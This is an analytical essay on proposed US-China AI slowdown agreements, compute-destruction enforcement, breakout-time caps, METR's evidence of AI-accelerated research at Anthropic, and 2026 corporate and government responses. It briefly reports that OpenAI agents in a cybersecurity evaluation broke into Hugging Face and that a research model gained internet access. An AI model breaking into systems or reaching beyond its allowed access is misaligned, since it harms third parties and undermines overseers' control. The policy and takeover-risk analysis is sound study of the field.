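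The most detailed scenario is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It describes, year by year, how the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the group, told Lawfare in August that the scenario is a recommendation and assumes the American government follows the authors' advice. They put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%, according to an interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo thinks there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

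### How Plan A would work

In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election and the winner makes a deal with China in 2029, about a year before AI systems could take over all the coding at an AI company. The authors think a deal is much safer if it starts before that point, because secret projects become far more worrying once an intelligence explosion is under way. Starting even earlier would be safer still, but they expect political support to be weaker then, because governments will become more willing to act as AI's effects grow.

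The deal may also come later than the scenario suggests. Kokotajlo's median estimate in July was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. If that is right, a deal signed in 2029 would start after full automation, which it is meant to precede.

The two countries would take joint control of new AI chips and track down the existing ones. Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for the plan, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the authors think the countries could find 98.5% of them. Inspectors from both sides would monitor the data centres. Customers' conversations with AI would stay private, but companies would have to publish their research and training methods. Publishing these would help laggards catch up and let outsiders see when a company was trying something dangerous.

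During the early 2030s, the countries gradually raise a shared ceiling on AI capability. Around 2035, they stop at AI that matches the top human experts in every field. Vast numbers of these systems then work on alignment until 2040, when the countries hand some decisions over to AI and superintelligence follows. If nobody has solved alignment by then, the pause can continue.

Plan A does not aim to go as slowly as possible, because it expects the agreement to fall apart eventually. It also estimates that a country using the missing 1.5% of chips would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The plan lasts 11 years, so such a project might be close to succeeding by the end of it.

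### What happens if the deal breaks down

Plan A restricts new algorithms but lets the stock of chips grow. It argues that it is safer to improve AI by running familiar designs on bigger computers, partly because people can still read the models' reasoning. New algorithms could also leak to secret projects, which would find it much harder to get a large data centre.

The scenario has computing power growing about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, roughly 100-fold in total, and another 100-fold by 2040. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that this growth makes a breakdown much more dangerous. He cites the scenario's estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion starting in 2033 would then be 25 times faster than one starting in 2030, and one starting in 2040 would be about 600 times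 faster.

Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower estimate, saying that ten times as much computing power would make progress about three times faster. This is close to Gan's assumption that research speed doubles when computing power quadruples. The table applies both estimates to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

| When the deal breaks down | Computing power compared with 2030 | Length if ten times the power gives five times the speed | Length if it gives three times the speed |
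|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Same | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 41 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 4.5 days |

A commenter on a forum copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that some steps take time however many chips a developer has. An experiment that needs a week to give a result, for example, will still need a week with more chips. Such waiting could slow the explosion considerably. If a tenth of the original year were waiting that chips can't shorten, the explosion would take about seven weeks in 2033 and five in 2040, even on the faster estimate. That would still leave little time for two governments to detect a violation, agree on what it means and respond.

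Two other changes would add to the danger. Under Plan A, companies publish their new algorithms before regulators decide which ones to ban, so a country that broke the deal could start using the banned ones immediately. More companies and countries would also have enough chips for a rapid explosion. In this version of the gunslinger problem, with more than two parties, each would have reason to fear that another might start first.

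How much this matters depends on what would happen without Plan A. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster can't do much more harm. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented a software-driven explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, the stockpile could create a danger that would not otherwise have existed.

### Would anyone destroy the data centres?

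Plan A addresses the growing stockpile through "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country could destroy the other's new data centres if the deal collapsed. Both would then have roughly the computing power they had before the deal. The data centres would have kill switches that both countries could use. As a cruder backup, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its in Canada, where the other side could easily seize or destroy them.

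Davidson doubts that the countries could detect a violation quickly and reliably enough. Responding within several days was quick when an intelligence explosion took a year, but it might be too slow in the 2030s. Even if the other side destroyed the data centres halfway through an explosion, the violator might keep what it had learned and have a big head start when both sides rebuilt.

The destruction would also have to be fast, and the violator might use its armed forces to defend its data centres. Davidson suggests keeping each country's forces far from the data centres. This becomes harder when more than two countries have advanced AI. If some European data centres were within China's reach and others within America's, the United States would have to trust China to destroy its share. China and Europe might even break the deal together.

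Davidson's biggest doubt about Plan A is whether a government would destroy a violator's data centres, knowing it would lose its own too. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps the peace by making each side hold back. Under Plan A, the same fear could stop a government from enforcing the agreement. By the late 2030s, enforcement might also require destroying chip factories and most of the robots, because otherwise the violator could quickly rebuild. That could mean wrecking most of the physical economy.

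China would have an extra reason to hesitate. In Davidson's reading of the plan, China has 20% of the world's computing power in 2040 and the United States has 35%. If both destroyed their new data centres, the remaining chips would be divided as they were before the deal, with 8% in China and 80% in the United States. China's computing power would fall from more than half that of the United States to a tenth.

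A simple example shows how growth weakens the threat. Suppose a country's position is worth 100 while the deal holds. If it destroys the data centres, it keeps 40. If it lets the violation pass and joins a race, it keeps 80, unless the race ends in a catastrophe that leaves it with nothing. It should destroy the data centres only if the chance of catastrophe is above 50%. If its economy later depends so heavily on AI that destruction would leave it with 20, the chance has to be above 75%. (These numbers are invented.)

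The threat therefore works best between governments that are very afraid of a race. In Gan's simulation, by contrast, the punishment is to restart the race, which a country won't do if it thinks racing is too dangerous. Having both punishments available would help, although neither threat might be convincing in a middle range of risk.

Other critics worry that a government would use its kill switch too readily. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that vulnerable data centres could invite a first strike or be destroyed during a false alarm. The forum essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that a country whose economy relied less on AI might destroy everyone's data centres simply to gain an advantage. In a follow-up comment, the essayist points out that radar can detect a missile launch, but nobody has an equally clear signal that an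 intelligence explosion has begun, so governments might have to rely on a panel of experts who disagreed.

Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval as the stockpile grows. This would avoid delays and loss of nerve, but it would also remove the people who might recognise a false alarm. If such a system had a 2% chance each year of acting by mistake, the chance of at least one mistake over Plan A's 11 years would be about 20%.

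Kokotajlo replies that compute destruction is a fail-safe, and that Plan A could work without it, though with more risk. If the deal broke down and both sides feared a race, they might fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway. Kill switches and exposed sites would let them destroy the compute without starting a world war. This answers the fear that compute destruction would make a crisis more violent well, but it does less to answer Davidson's main doubt, because a government unwilling to use a kill switch probably wouldn't fire missiles either.

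### Limiting chips first

Davidson would instead start by banning new data centres and chip factories while letting AI improve slowly through better software. The stockpile of chips would then stop growing, so if the agreement broke down, the resulting intelligence explosion would be slower.

This has two drawbacks. AI systems might reach high capability through designs whose reasoning people can't read, and better software could spread to secret projects. Davidson thinks better security could partly solve the second problem, as could favouring algorithms that work well only on very large computers.

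Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer. The best argument for limiting chips first is that it keeps more options open. If software turns out to be the more dangerous route, governments can allow more data centres later. If they allow the data centres first and then find they can't detect violations quickly enough, they will have to destroy assets that companies and voters badly want to keep.

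The AI Futures Project, which published Plan A, is open to this. In comments on its launch post, a staff member at Lightcone, which helped produce the scenario, describes a version that relies mainly on limiting chips and thinks this alone might gain 15 to 30 years. Someone replied that this version is one of about five plans that can compete with the published one. The disagreement is mostly about whether the bigger threat is a secret project that copies better algorithms or an open breakdown between countries with enormous numbers of chips. Secret projects may be the bigger threat while an agreement is working, but chip stockpiles matter more if the agreement is likely to collapse.

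### Setting the cap by breakout time

A proposal from September 2026 would apply the logic of the Iran deal to AI. Regulators would ask how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI, rather than whether a model is dangerous. The proposal sets the minimum at two to three years. "Dangerous" here means AI that can improve itself without people or help someone carry out a biological attack.

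The margin is this large because AI progress speeds itself up. The table compares two invented cases in which a team starting halfway to dangerous AI needs 24 months to get there. In one, the team moves at a constant speed. In the other, each further tenth of the way takes 30% less time than the one before.

| Where the cap is, as a share of the way to dangerous AI | Breakout time at constant speed | Breakout time with accelerating progress |
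|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 months | 24 months |
| 60% | 19 months | 15 months |
| 70% | 14 months | 9 months |
| 80% | 10 months | 5 months |
| 90% | 5 months | 2 months |

If the other parties need seven months to respond, a treaty could set the cap at 85% of the way to the capability threshold if progress is constant, but would have to set it at 75% if progress accelerates. With accelerating progress, if the cap is 70% but the models are really at 80%, breakout time falls by almost half.

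The two-to-three-year target also allows for errors in the estimate. The proposal's author would rather aim for three years and turn out to have one than aim for one year and turn out to have four months. A year would give slow institutions time to act, although the author admits this figure is somewhat arbitrary.

The author thinks AI is only one to two years from improving itself without people at current rates of progress, so a two-to-three-year margin would require undoing some of the progress already made. The author is inclined to delete the most advanced models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-6. But deletion could set AI back only to the level of the best model that anyone can already download, which the author estimates is six to eight months behind the leaders. The rest of the margin would have to come from limits on chips. Regulators could trade limits on models against limits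 on chips, for example by permitting an older model with twice as many chips.

The body overseeing the agreement could also lower the cap during the pause. If someone published a method that made training 20% more efficient, the body might order companies to delete their best permitted model and go back to the previous one. In principle, this deals with the shrinking margin that ends the agreement in Gan's simulation. But regulators would have to notice the change and estimate its effect. The company with the best model would have good reason to dispute their estimate, because it would lose the most from a lower cap.

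### Where each design stops, and who may move the line

The fixed training cap in the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is much easier to check than a breakout time, but as algorithms improve, developers can train more capable models with the same amount of computing power. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every year despite the draft's ban on some research, then after three years a training run at the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve as much as a run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP did at the start, which is twice what DeepSeek-R1 took. The parties would have to keep lowering the cap to prevent the capability it allows from rising.

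Another design has no agreed limit. In 2025, supporters of deterrence proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", under which states sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance. The sabotage could range from secretly spoiling a training run to bombing a data centre. They argue that the leading AI powers are already in this position, because large AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

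| Design | Where it stops | Does the margin shrink during a pause? | Who may move the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | At the level of top human experts | Yes, as chips accumulate | The United States and China, by bargaining |
| Davidson's alternative | Wherever the parties choose, but with fewer chips | More slowly, as software improves | The parties, by allowing more software or more chips |
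| Breakout-time cap | At least two to three years before dangerous AI | Not if regulators lower the limits in time | A body overseeing the agreement |
| MIRI draft | Below the training scale of leading models in 2025 | Slowly, as algorithms improve | The parties, by changing the numbers |
| Sabotage | Wherever a rival decides to act | There is no pause, so it shrinks as AI advances | Each state for itself |

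Plan A stops AI development closest to an advantage threshold. AI that matches the top human experts in every field can also do AI research, so the countries could start an intelligence explosion at any time during the long pause of the late 2030s. Only the rules and the threat of destruction would prevent one. The MIRI draft stops development much earlier, which gives the parties more time to respond to a violation but requires them to give up most of the benefits AI could bring in the meantime.

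Plan A argues that a complete shutdown would be unstable because people would tire of waiting. Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, expects Plan A to fail as written, because people using AI to solve alignment would probably reach wrong answers and press on regardless. But *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Soares as saying that an attempt might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut down AI development. An early strict halt could therefore fail because the danger isn't yet obvious, while a later one would depend on governments recognising the warning signs in time.

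They would also need a way to agree on how to respond to those signs. In one episode of Plan A, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the technique, but Chinese regulators think it is safe. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and shout at each other until China gives way. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this isn't much of an agreement. International agreements are usually meant to replace this kind of contest with a procedure, and without such a procedure governments might refuse to put their economies at each other's mercy.

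One of Plan A's authors replied that even handling disputes case by case would be much better than the current situation, and that they would welcome a better procedure. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by a researcher at the AI testing organisation METR, makes a stronger case for the loose approach. It argues that nobody can write good rules for alignment in advance because the science is too new, but that if all research were public, experts everywhere could notice a dangerous practice, argue about it and check whether companies had stopped. The post concedes that this would be very hard politically, since companies would have to give up extremely valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead.

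Openness would probably help governments agree on the facts, but they could still disagree about what to do, and the time they spend arguing adds to their response time. Governments have time to negotiate for a month when a breakout takes two years, but on Davidson's figures an explosion in 2033 could be over in half that time. A procedure for moving the line therefore needs a default, such as an automatic temporary ban on any technique that one side considers dangerous. One side could abuse this to block a rival's useful work, which is perhaps acceptable near a threshold but would be annoying years before it.

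The legal scholar Peter Salib argued in October 2026 that China will reject permanent second place. If so, an agreement that froze the American lead would have little chance. Plan A avoids this problem by letting China catch up, and it expects China to welcome an enforced tie because China is currently losing.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that Chinese leaders see themselves as losing. China was perhaps eight months behind the United States in AI but ahead in making batteries, robots and many other things, and its leaders may not believe that an eight-month lead would be decisive. Plan A's defenders reply that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal.

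Davidson has the opposite worry, that the deal will work well enough to bring China level and then collapse. China's industrial strength might then let it win the race. Davidson doesn't consider this a decisive objection, because Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the chance of Chinese dominance. But parity also makes cheating more attractive, as it does for the equal rivals in Gan's simulation. Letting China catch up, the concession most likely to persuade it to sign, could therefore make the agreement harder for both countries to keep.

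## How close the thresholds looked in 2026, and what companies and governments did

An agreement that sets its limits by breakout time requires an estimate of how far away the threshold is. In November 2026 METR, an AI testing organisation, published two attempts to measure progress towards automated AI research. One tested publicly available models, and the other examined how fast Anthropic was improving its models, including unreleased ones. Neither covered decisive military capability, the other candidate for an advantage threshold.

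### Dating the threshold by the length of tasks

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon on mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

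Nobody knows how long a task an AI would have to complete before it could automate research. The table shows how much the projected date depends on that length if this trend continues unchanged.

| Task an AI must be able to complete | Doublings needed from 27 hours | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| One month of skilled work | 2.7 | 10 months |
| One year | 6.2 | 22 months |
| Ten years | 9.5 | 34 months |

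Measurement errors matter less than this. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current doubling time, horizons grow by that factor in only about four months.

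The early part of the trend may also be misleading. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that AI progressed from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length, so this unevenness matters less for recent models.

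A more serious doubt is whether tasks with checkable answers resemble research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also tested models on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

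Data from inside the companies are similarly uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such data with estimates derived from METR's chart. The estimated length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time is 33 times the length OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times Google's.

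With a doubling time of 3.6 months, even a gap that large would delay the threshold by only about a year and a half, so AI would still reach it fairly soon. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the estimates predicted. If that continues, the delay will keep getting longer.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

The second measurement is more direct because it estimates how much AI is already speeding up AI research. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

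The main evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are.

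Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. According to a summary by Globaia, METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the work and may have missed some.

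Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that a doubling of AI progress implies a much larger increase in the productivity of research labour. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) AI improves through more training computing power and better algorithms. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both experiments and labour. If these are equally important, and computing power for experiments hasn't sped up, research labour has to become about four to nine times as productive. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's best guess is a factor of about ten. Anthropic staff informally put it at about 12.

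Cotra calculates that if such gains compound, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. This extrapolation goes far beyond the data, which cover one year at one company.

### Crossing a threshold without seeing it

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that the company reaches this threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

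Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had greatly sped up research but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version of the report that METR had read. The private version's central estimate was a speed-up factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

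In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

By early November, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it warned in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing of 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Cotra read METR's evidence as showing that Anthropic had already met the threshold on observed progress too.

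Twice the old speed of progress is a warning line on a rising curve, not a capability threshold where consequences change abruptly. Even the company, which had the best data on its own research, needed about three months to decide whether it had crossed the line. An AI agreement would probably have to use lines like this one.

Counting expected progress makes the threshold a more useful warning, because a government or company that waits for proof may have little time left. It also gives more discretion to whoever makes the forecast. If an agreement restricted a company once it expected to double its pace, the company would have an incentive to forecast slightly less than that.

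### What a rival can see

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could conclude that progress jumped once, when the Mythos model appeared, and otherwise continued at the same pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included, so a rival without inside information might have missed a doubling in the speed of progress.

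Faster progress also makes delays in releasing models matter more. A company that keeps each model private for four months hides four months of progress, but if the pace doubles, it hides progress that would once have taken eight months. In formal models of hidden capability, a longer delay makes restraint harder, and faster progress increases the hidden lead even if the delay stays the same.

The range of METR's estimates shows how uncertain a rival's calculation would be. Suppose a threshold is 24 months away at the old pace. If a developer moves 1.1 times as fast, it needs 22 months. At 1.4 times the old pace it needs 17 months, at 1.9 times it needs 13, and at 2.9 times only eight. The longest of these gives other governments plenty of time to detect a violation and respond, while the shortest leaves one month to spare if they need seven. (The 24 months are invented, and the example assumes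 that the pace doesn't rise any further.)

METR saw evidence that could have narrowed this range, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions covered METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, which a rival would want to know. Globaia reports that METR thinks the public has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

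As with nuclear inspections, the information that would reassure a rival could also help it, so METR published its conclusion without most of the evidence. The sensor at the Soviet missile factory similarly showed whether a missile was banned without revealing its design. But both superpowers could check the sensor, whereas a Chinese official reading METR's report has to trust an American nonprofit that let an American company remove the best evidence.

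Companies can also disclose such figures themselves. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732* (2026) that on 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published training figures for the company's internal models, including an unreleased one. A key training measure for the unreleased model had fallen to 0.732. Rivals can infer that OpenAI has a better model than its public ones, but nobody has a formula for converting 0.732 into a breakout time.

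### Forecasts from 2027 to 2040

The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts on 10 November in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The update's unanimous view is now that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By contrast, Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who debated Daniel Kokotajlo on the podcast *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), has a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

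These dates refer to different events, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. The table lists the forecasts and the target that OpenAI set for itself in *Research acceleration* (2026).

| Source | Event | Forecast or target |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI can replace the best AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | AI research is fully automated | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
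| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher working under human supervision | Target of March 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | More than 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Kokotajlo and Erdil both forecast only one event, and Kokotajlo's probability for it is about two and a half times Erdil's. If we assume a constant hazard rate over the 25 months to the end of 2028, Erdil's figure implies a 5% chance of such an explosion in the next six months, and Kokotajlo's implies at least 15%. Both agreed that the world needs a serious plan, though Erdil thinks it's too early to pause.

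A government that took both forecasters seriously would be very uncertain about when the threshold would be reached. In the earlier worked example, wide uncertainty and a large prize together made cheating tempting long before the most likely date.

Forecasts can also change suddenly even when AI progresses smoothly. In July, Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, about 29 months away. By late November, it was slightly before the end of 2027, about 13 months away. The expected wait had shrunk by 16 months in four months. If two governments shared this view, one report could take them from feeling safe to feeling tempted to break their agreement.

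### Why some people expect no jump

Erdil mainly doubts that AI could greatly speed up research with a fixed pool of computing power. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, because the evidence isn't strong enough to justify more.

Cotra's calculation can show how much experiments might slow things down. Suppose algorithms and training computing power originally contributed equally to progress, and labour and experiments are equally important for finding algorithms. If AI multiplies research labour by L while computing power keeps growing as before, the overall pace becomes

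(1 + √L)/2

times the old one. This simplified version ignores the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

| Increase in research labour | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 9 times | 2 |
| 100 times | 5.5 |
| 1,000 times | 16 |

The shortage of computing power makes the curve much flatter, but the danger of a jump remains. If full automation raised a company's research labour from ten times the human level to a thousand times within a few weeks, the pace would still rise from about twice the old pace to 16 times. Whether there is a threshold depends largely on whether labour can grow that suddenly.

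In a note on Anthropic's data, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that delegating tasks to AI is several steps removed from automating a whole process, and further still from an intelligence explosion. A year earlier, many people had expected software output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have now roughly reached that point, but they ship software only moderately faster, and the benefits for users remain unclear. Anthropic's figures partly fit this pattern. In June, the company reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, while METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast.

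Narayanan expects AI to take over any task that people can specify clearly. People would keep the essential but hard-to-define work between those tasks, so progress would still depend on them. If researchers all use similar models, their ideas may also become more alike, and science as a whole could slow even as each researcher gets more done.

The human bottleneck is a good reason to expect gradual progress for now, but if AI ever removed it, the final speed-up would be more abrupt. If people still have to do a tenth of research work at their old speed, labour can't become more than ten times as productive, even if AI does the rest instantly. By the formula above, this limits the overall pace to about 2.1 times the old one, which is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic. If the human share falls to 1%, the limit rises to 5.5 times, and if it falls to zero, labour no longer limits the pace.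 Automating the last few per cent of human work would therefore speed up research more than all the earlier automation. Narayanan thinks people will keep that share, and that regulating a fully closed loop, in which AI improves itself without them, would be better than limiting computing power.

Diffusion is the other reason to doubt a decisive jump. Suppose a follower matches each of the leader's advances after eight months. If the leader doubles its pace, the follower doubles its own eight months later, and the lag is still eight months. But the leader's advantage in capability is then equal to 16 months of progress at the old pace. Diffusion keeps the lag from growing, but it doesn't guarantee that the follower can defend itself during those eight months.

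### What the companies did

In July, while many employees of AI companies were calling for a slowdown, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

On 18 August, according to Axios, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn from rewards. It paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). OpenAI resumed training its leading models without live internet access.

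The companies' leaders also called for a slower pace. OpenAI wrote in September that rapid self-improvement was not necessarily something to pursue, and that the decision should depend on whether people could keep control and on informed democratic choices. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued the same month that AI was increasingly building its own successors and called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also publicly supported slowing down. In November, Pachocki urged AI companies to set joint limits on development and warned that methods for understanding and monitoring AI might not keep up.

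Joint limits may be illegal. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks. Altman had said safety work needn't wait for one.

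The theory of cartels, which earlier helped explain why an AI agreement might break down, is also the basis of the legal case against making one, because customers could lose out if competitors agree to improve their products more slowly. But the threat of a lawsuit makes it risky for companies to discuss the details that a workable agreement needs, such as a common limit, inspections and penalties. Each company can still pause alone, but that kind of restraint is the most vulnerable to a rival that keeps going. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

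### What governments did

President Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" in September, according to the Associated Press. He had softened by early November, when Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that later that month he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed any form of robust regulation.

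Trump's objection that slowing down lets China catch up is correct if the United States pauses alone. It is weaker against a mutual pause, because China would stop too, although it could still close some of the gap by copying what the United States had already done.

Only a deal between the two governments could test this. In September they agreed to hold talks on AI, with a round due in November, but that agreement doesn't require restraint from either side. It is unclear whether the November round took place or what it produced.

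On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

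Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on 30 November for nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. His office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China. But if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, governments would be negotiating these principles while AI was taking over AI research.

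Even shallow agreements like these could shorten response times. If companies get used to reporting incidents and admitting outside testers, they won't have to set up those processes for a later agreement during a crisis.

### Did the temptation show?

As automated research came nearer in 2026, more people at the leading companies asked for a slowdown, at least in public. If only an advantage threshold had been approaching, interest in restraint should in theory have fallen, because each company would have had more to gain by racing. The most likely explanation is that fear of a disaster grew along with the potential gains, as we would expect if the advantage and disaster thresholds are close together.

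There are other explanations. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that current systems could cause harm, so it could have raised support for a slowdown even if nobody had changed their mind about when AI would automate research. A leading company also benefits from a freeze that preserves its lead. And Anthropic's warnings about its threshold appeared in a securities filing, where companies have legal reasons to disclose risks fully.

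Statements alone are weak evidence, because a company that planned to cheat would also have reason to make them. Suppose we think there is an even chance that a company would keep an agreement. If 90% of companies that would keep one call for a slowdown, and 70% of those that would break one do the same, hearing the call raises the chance to only 56%. (These percentages are invented.)

OpenAI's pauses are better evidence because the company gave up working time. The second lasted 11 days, about an eighth of a three-month lead. It shows that a leading company will briefly stop its most valuable work when it fears its systems are unsafe, even without a promise from its rivals. But OpenAI was fixing its own security and could restart when it chose. Keeping to a limit for years while a competitor might be cheating would be much harder.

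The companies' continued racing is consistent with either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust problem, in which companies would prefer a mutual pause but still race as long as they expect the others to. The two would look the same from outside in 2026, with every company calling for restraint and none stopping for long. They would look different only if someone offered a mutual pause that each side could verify. Companies in a trust problem would accept it and comply, while those in a prisoner's dilemma would look for a way round it. Nobody has made such an offer, and the rivals had no binding limit on AI capability to break.

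Anthropic's own threshold was the nearest thing to a limit. The company said more confidently in its public report than in its private one that it was below the threshold. But it also gave METR the access that exposed the difference, and then declared the threshold met before it considered the observed evidence sufficient. A rival government would find it hard to tell from this whether the company was being evasive or was honestly unsure. The first disputes under a real agreement may well be about how to measure a number close to the limit, long before anyone finds a secret data centre.
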